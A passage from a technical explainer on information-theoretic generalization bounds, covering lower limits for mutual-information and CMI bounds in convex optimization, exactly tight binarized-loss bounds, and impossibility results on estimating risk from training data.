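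Lamb and colleagues also prefer their certificates to a held-out estimate because the certificates depend on the length of the update. A held-out estimate depends only on the number of errors and the number of examples, so it would be the same for an 80-bit update and a 28-million-bit update that made the same mistakes. Across their five judges and four benchmarks, the length of the update predicted the certificate much better than the size of the pretrained model did. However, the certificate is only a bound on the error, and the longer LoRA updates usually made fewer errors on test data even though their certificates were vacuous.

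## How tight can either kind of bound be?

A certificate can be loose because the reference distribution Q is a poor substitute for P_W. Knowing the exact value of I(S;W), or of the CMI, for any algorithm and any µ would remove this problem. But the standard bound for a bounded loss would still be vacuous in some very simple learning problems where the generalization error is tiny.

### What an accurate learner has to reveal

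These problems belong to stochastic convex optimization. The output w is a vector of d weights with norm at most 1, and each example z defines a convex (bowl-shaped) loss over such vectors, with bounded slope. The learner tries to minimize the population risk, and its excess risk is how far its population risk is above the minimum. Livni (2024), in *Information Theoretic Lower Bounds for Information Theoretic Upper Bounds*, considers this an ideal setting for studying models with more weights than examples. A rule that only minimizes the empirical risk may overfit unless n grows with d, but stochastic gradient descent reaches an excess risk of ε with on the order of 1/ε² examples for any d.

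For example, let each of the d coordinates of z be 1/√d or −1/√d with equal probability, and let the loss be ‖w‖²/2 − w·z, where w·z is the sum of the products of matching coordinates. The learner returns the average of its n training examples. For any d, its average excess risk is 1/(2n) and its average generalization error is 1/n, which is 0.0001 for n = 10,000.

Each coordinate of the output is an average of 10,000 random signs and carries 5.33 nats of information, the entropy of the share of heads in 10,000 fair coin flips. The output has d = 640,000 coordinates, so I(S;W) is 3.4 million nats. The loss has a range of length 2, so σ = 1 and the bound is 26.

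CMI is finite but no more useful here. A training example z contributes z/n to the output, and z·z = 1, so w·z is larger by 1/n = 0.0001 than it would be for a fresh example. The other training examples add noise with standard deviation 1/√(nd) = 0.0000125. Someone who labels an example as training data whenever w·z is above 0.00005 makes a mistake about three times in 100,000. The output therefore reveals almost every coin flip, and CMI is close to its maximum of n ln 2. For a loss with a range of length 2, the CMI bound is 2.35, which is larger than the range.

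Livni proves that no learner can be just as accurate with a much smaller I(S;W). The proof uses nearly the same loss, ‖w − z‖², on data whose coordinates may favour one sign. For any learner that gets within about 1/n of the lowest empirical risk, some µ makes I(S;W) at least of order d/n, up to logarithms. The standard bound is then at least of order √d/n. With 10,000 examples, and ignoring constants, it exceeds 1 above about 100 million weights. Adding noise to the output does not help, because enough noise to reduce I(S;W) sufficiently also ruins the accuracy. Yet a classical argument that uses no information measure limits the average gap to order 1/√n for every d.

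Mutual information of order d could come from storing a single example in full, as the learner that returns its first training example does. CMI rules this out because it is at most one bit per example, but it does not give useful bounds for convex optimization either. *Limitations of Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Gradient Descent Methods* (Haghifam, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues, 2022) shows that none of the mutual information, CMI or PAC-Bayes bounds can establish the best possible error rate for gradient descent.

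In *Information Complexity of Stochastic Convex Optimization*, Attias, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024) extended the result for CMI to every accurate learner. They constructed a problem in which any learner with excess risk ε has a CMI of at least order 1/ε² for some µ. The best learners need only about 1/ε² examples. With that many, their CMI is proportional to n, so the bound does not shrink as ε does. For ε = 0.01, about 10,000 examples are enough to learn, but the CMI bound would not fall to 0.01 until n reached about 100 million, again ignoring constants. If the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward at least as fast as a fixed parabola, both the CMI and the required number of examples are of order 1/ε, so the bound does not shrink in that case either.

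The proof also gives an attack like the one on w·z. For any accurate learner that uses close to the minimum number of examples, there is a µ for which an adversary can identify a constant fraction of the training set while rarely mistaking fresh examples for training examples. So some memorization is unavoidable in these problems. Bounds that treat one pair of examples at a time have the same limitation.

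### Loss differences

These results concern the weights. A lower limit on the information in the weights does not imply a lower limit on the information in quantities calculated from them, such as the loss differences within the pairs of the supersample.

Yueksel (2026), in *An Accuracy–Information Tradeoff for Loss-Difference Conditional Mutual Information*, proves a lower limit for the loss differences themselves. The theorem has these conditions:

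- The loss is a smooth convex function of w·z, such as the logistic loss, with a nonzero slope at zero. It may include a regularizer, a penalty on large weights, whose curvature and growth follow the same power r ≥ 2 of the weights' length.
- The coordinates of z are independent and equal to ±1/√d, each with its own probability of a plus sign, and d is at least a constant multiple of n.
- The learner is proper, meaning that its output has length at most 1, and its average excess risk is at most ε for every distribution of this kind.
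- The number of examples is close to the minimum needed for that accuracy, which is of order 1/ε for a squared-length penalty and 1/ε² without a penalty.

For every such learner, there is a distribution for which the loss differences carry on the order of n bits about the coins. The theorem has to refer to the worst distribution because a learner that always returns the best w for one particular µ is optimal for that µ, and its loss differences carry no information about the coins.

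The proof uses an inequality about a fair coin. Let Y be any number that depends on the coin, and let Y′ be Y with its sign reversed when the coin lands tails. Then Y carries at least (average of Y′)²/(2 · average of Y²) nats of information about the coin. When Y is the difference between the losses on the two examples in a pair, Y′ is the held-out loss minus the training loss, so its average is the generalization error. Yueksel shows that an accurate learner must have an average Y′ of at least order ε for typical distributions in the family, and that its weights must be so close to the best ones that the loss differences are only of order ε. The ratio is therefore a constant, and each pair reveals a constant fraction of a bit.

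In the example of averaged sign vectors, each difference is 0.0001 with a standard deviation of about 0.000018, and its sign nearly always reveals how the coin landed. The standard bound multiplies √(2 · information) by the length of the loss's range, which is 2, about 20,000 times the typical difference. The largest possible difference therefore sets the bound's scale, even though it has almost no effect on the generalization error.

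| Averaged sign vectors, n = 10,000, d = 640,000 | Value |
|---|---|
| True generalization error | 0.0001 |
| Root-mean-square loss difference | 0.000102 |
| Yueksel's limit on the gap for any proper learner | 0.04 |
| Standard loss-difference bound | 2.35 |

Replacing the range with the root-mean-square difference gives the bound the right order again, but it makes the information term unnecessary. The average of any quantity is at most its root mean square, so the root-mean-square difference already bounds the generalization error. Multiplying it by √(2 · information) tightens the bound only if the information is below half a nat per pair. In Yueksel's measurements of this learner, with n from 50 to 3,000 and slightly uneven coordinates, the root-mean-square bound was 12–13% above the true generalization error, and the standard bound was at least 128 to 6,290 times that error.

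A better scale also tightens the original I(S;W) bound. For any fixed w, the product w·z is a sum of d small independent terms, so the loss is 1/√d-sub-Gaussian. With this σ, the bound falls from 26 to 0.033. But using this σ requires assuming that the coordinates are independent under µ.

Yueksel's theorem establishes orders of magnitude but not useful constants. In the simplest case it guarantees only about 0.0004 bits per pair, while the measured values were about 0.9. The theorem's guarantee can also fail when its conditions don't hold. If the slope at zero is zero, the learner that always returns w = 0 is perfect and reveals nothing. If d is much smaller than n/ln n, rounding the weights can give a learner that is equally accurate up to a factor of 2 but reveals far less than n bits.

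Information in the weights does not determine information in the losses either. Yueksel compares the averaging learner with one that rescales the average, which is the best response to a different penalty. Because the rescaling can be undone exactly, the two learners' outputs carry the same information about the training set. But when n = 10,000 and the same small amount of noise is added to both learners' loss differences, the averaging learner's differences carry at most 65 bits about the coins for any distribution in the family, while the rescaling learner's carry at least 1,250 bits for one distribution in it.

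### Bounds that are exact

Other information bounds equal the true error, constant included. One covers the average of n normal data points with squared loss. For n = 10,000 and variance 1, the individual-sample bound was 71 times the true error of 2v/n, but a different use of the same lemma gives exactly 2v/n. Let a be the distance from the true mean m to the output and b the distance from m to one training example, both with their signs. The population risk minus the loss on that example is

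a² + v − (a − b)² = v − b² + 2ab

The term v − b² does not depend on the output and averages to zero over examples, so only 2ab matters. Given the example, the output is normal with variance (n − 1)v/n², and its mean is b/n away from m. The reference is a normal distribution with mean m and the same variance. The KL divergence between the two distributions is b²/(2(n − 1)v), and under the reference 2ab has mean 0 and variance 4b²(n − 1)v/n². By the lemma, the average of 2ab given the example is at most the square root of twice the product of that variance and the divergence, which is 2b²/n. Averaging over examples gives a bound of 2v/n.

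Every step is tight, because the Donsker–Varadhan inequality behind the lemma becomes an equality when the two distributions are normal with the same variance and the function is linear in the output. But the reference distribution is centred on m, which is unknown.

Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Exactly Tight Information-theoretic Generalization Bounds via Binary Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, obtain exact bounds for any algorithm and any bounded loss. Their method turns each loss into a random bit. For example, a loss of 0.3 becomes 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise, so the average bit equals the average loss. Suppose a fair coin decides whether we see the bit for a training example or for a held-out one. The information between the bit and the coin is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much one draw reveals about which of two equally likely distributions it came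 from. Here it depends only on the average empirical risk and the average population risk, which is why the bounds can be exact.

For the medical model with a 2% error rate on its training records and 7% on new ones, that information is 0.00768 nats. Given this value and an empirical risk of 2%, the only possible population risk is 7%. The square-root form of the bound would allow a gap of up to 12.4 percentage points between the two risks.

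Dong and colleagues report that their approach overcomes limitations of earlier bounds in certain convex optimization problems. This is compatible with Yueksel's theorem, which does not cover such bounds. With averaged sign vectors, for example, the exact loss difference reveals the coin almost completely, about 0.69 nats. If the loss is instead rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 and turned into a random bit, the bit reveals only about a billionth of a nat, and even the square-root formula gives the correct gap of 0.00005 on the rescaled loss. Turning the loss into a bit acts like adding noise as large as the loss's range, which hides the small differences that identify the training examples. Yueksel finds that adding normally distributed noise of this size also gives a bound of the right order.

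Discarding information can make a bound tighter, but it also leaves the bound depending on little more than the two risks. When the bound is exact, the information term is the generalization error in another form. According to *On Unified and Sharpened CMI Bounds for Generalization Errors*, binarized losses give the tightest of the supersample bounds. However, a bound calculated from losses covers only the loss function used, whereas a bound based on the weights covers many.

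### Estimating the risk from the training set

The exact bounds depend on µ, but a practitioner would prefer a bound that can be computed from the training set and is still close to the population risk for every µ. Gastpar and colleagues call a bound uniformly tight if it is close to the population risk for all algorithms and all distributions, and they prove that no such bound exists when a model class is large compared with the training set. Their proofs concern estimators, which are rules that guess the population risk from the available information. A tight bound is a good estimator, and adding the margin of error to a good estimator gives a tight bound.

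Suppose that a network can label 10,000 photographs in every possible way, so that its VC dimension d is at least 10,000. One of those labellings, chosen at random, is the truth. The training set consists of n = 5,000 draws from the photographs. Now compare two algorithms that always fit the training data perfectly:

- One has a favourite labelling and returns it whenever it fits the training data. By luck, the favourite is the truth, so the population risk is 0.
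- The other picks at random among all the labellings that fit. At least half of the photographs are not in the training set, and about half of its labels for those are wrong, so the population risk is at least about 0.25.

An estimator that sees only the training set and the returned labelling cannot distinguish the random picker from the lucky algorithm. A guess below 1/8 is off by at least about 1/8 for the random picker, and a guess above 1/8 is off by at least 1/8 for the lucky algorithm. By the theorem, for n ≤ d/2 and large d, any estimator is wrong by about 1/8 or more in roughly half of the cases for at least one kind of algorithm. The paper applies this result to VC bounds, bounds based on the size of the weights, and some PAC-Bayes and compression bounds, though it notes that others may classify these bounds differently. The theorem does not apply to estimates from a held-out set,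 because that set supplies new data.

### When the bound may depend on the algorithm

Knowing which algorithm produced the labelling would help in that comparison, so Gastpar and colleagues also give the estimator a complete description of the algorithm. With this description, the estimator can be accurate for an algorithm that ignores its data. But if an algorithm learns certain parts of a rich class well, no estimator of its risk can be accurate for all distributions over the class.

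Their main illustration has q possible labels, where q is a prime number. An input is a list of d whole numbers from 0 to q − 1. The correct label is the remainder when a weighted sum of these numbers is divided by q, and the learner has to find the d weights. Any two different rules disagree on a fraction 1 − 1/q of all inputs, so a learner that returns one of these rules has a population risk of either 0 or 1 − 1/q. With 11 labels, the possible risks are 0 and about 0.91.

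With fewer examples than weights, the data cannot determine the rule, so the learner needs a preference. Suppose it prefers a family of rules with only n free weights. If the true rule is in this family, n examples usually identify it. If it is outside the family, n examples give n equations for n unknowns, and for 11 labels these have exactly one solution about 90% of the time. In both cases the learner usually finds a preferred rule that fits every training example, so it cannot tell from a perfect fit whether the population risk is 0 or 0.91.

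With 11 labels, any estimator of the risk is wrong by at least 0.45 with probability above 0.4, averaged over a suitable set of true rules. For comparison, a coin flip between 0 and 0.91 would be wrong half the time. With two labels, where the rules are the parity functions, the possible risks are 0 and 0.5, and any estimator is wrong by at least 0.25 with probability at least 0.14.

The theorem concerns weighted sums of remainders, which are very different from photographs, but Gastpar and colleagues point out that even simple networks can represent parity functions and that certain architectures provably learn some of them with stochastic gradient descent. This makes the theorem relevant to at least some neural networks, but it does not show that ordinary image classifiers behave this way.

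### Which algorithms have tight bounds

Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Which Algorithms Have Tight Generalization Bounds?*, ask how tight a bound can be for one algorithm and a fixed collection of distributions. Their first result applies to any class with a large VC dimension d and a training set of at most √d/10 examples. They show that the class contains a set of hypotheses that is a problem for any algorithm that returns a member of the set whenever one fits the data. For such an algorithm, there is a collection of distributions on which every estimator is wrong by at least 1/4 with probability at least 1/6. With 10,000 training examples, this result requires a VC dimension of at least 10 billion, whereas the 2023 theorem, which covers estimators that don't use knowledge of the algorithm, requires only 20,000. They list training-set sizes between √d and d as an open question.

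Their positive result is that a tight bound exists if the algorithm is sufficiently stable, meaning that removing several training examples hardly changes its loss. To see why, suppose we remove a few hundred examples, train on the rest and test on the ones removed. The test loss estimates the risk of the model trained on the remaining examples, and stability makes it a good estimate for the model trained on everything.

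Gastpar and colleagues also relate the existence of tight bounds to a conditional variance. When µ is drawn at random from the collection and S is then drawn from µ, several distributions in the collection could usually have produced the same S. If the output's population risk is nearly the same under all the plausible ones, the average of those risks is a good estimate. If the risk varies a lot, no estimate is good. In the problem with 11 labels, the risk could be 0 or 0.91, and S gives little evidence for either value.

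This explains why not knowing µ can make the mutual information impossible to estimate but leave the risk easy to estimate. For the learner that returns the first of 100 examples, the 100 different values in S are strong evidence that the number K of possible values is above 1,700, but they give no upper limit on K. The bound could therefore be anywhere from 0.19 to infinity. The learner's population risk is 1 − 1/K, which is at least 0.999 under every plausible µ.

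### Whether uniform tightness matters

Gastpar and colleagues conclude from the 2023 theorems that anyone who proposes a bound for large models should state an assumption that makes it tight. The assumption should either limit the bound to a specified set of natural distributions or give the algorithm a property that prevents it from learning the problematic classes. Without such an assumption, a bound can be valid for every µ, but it must be loose for some algorithms and distributions.

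*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives a more general argument for the need for assumptions. In its example, a learner has seen three values of a function from 19 inputs to 19 outputs. The 19¹⁶ functions that fit those values are split equally among the 19 possible outputs for any fourth input. Experience with earlier problems does not remove the difficulty, because predicting the next problem from past ones is a learning problem of the same kind. Useful prediction therefore needs a preference among functions that does not come from the data.

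Gastpar and colleagues raise several objections to their own interpretation. Their definition of a large model class may not fit the cases that matter in practice, because it requires that no algorithm can learn most of the distributions in the collection. Some published bounds may use more information than the theorems allow. Uniform tightness may also be unimportant, since a user can often tell whether a bound is tight for a given trained model.

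The first and last objections are strong. The photograph example treats every labelling as equally likely, including those in which neighbouring frames of the same cat have unrelated labels. A user can also sometimes see that a bound is tight. For example, the safety judges with 91-bit updates had certificates close to the error measured on the data. The theorem for n ≤ d/2 does not apply to them, because there are at most 2⁹¹ judges with an update that short, so their VC dimension is at most 91.

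These certificates still depend on an assumption of the kind that Gastpar and colleagues ask for. They are low only because the pretrained model was already close to a good judge. For a task the model handled badly, no 91-bit update would fit the examples, and the certificate would be valid but high, even if a longer update could solve the task.
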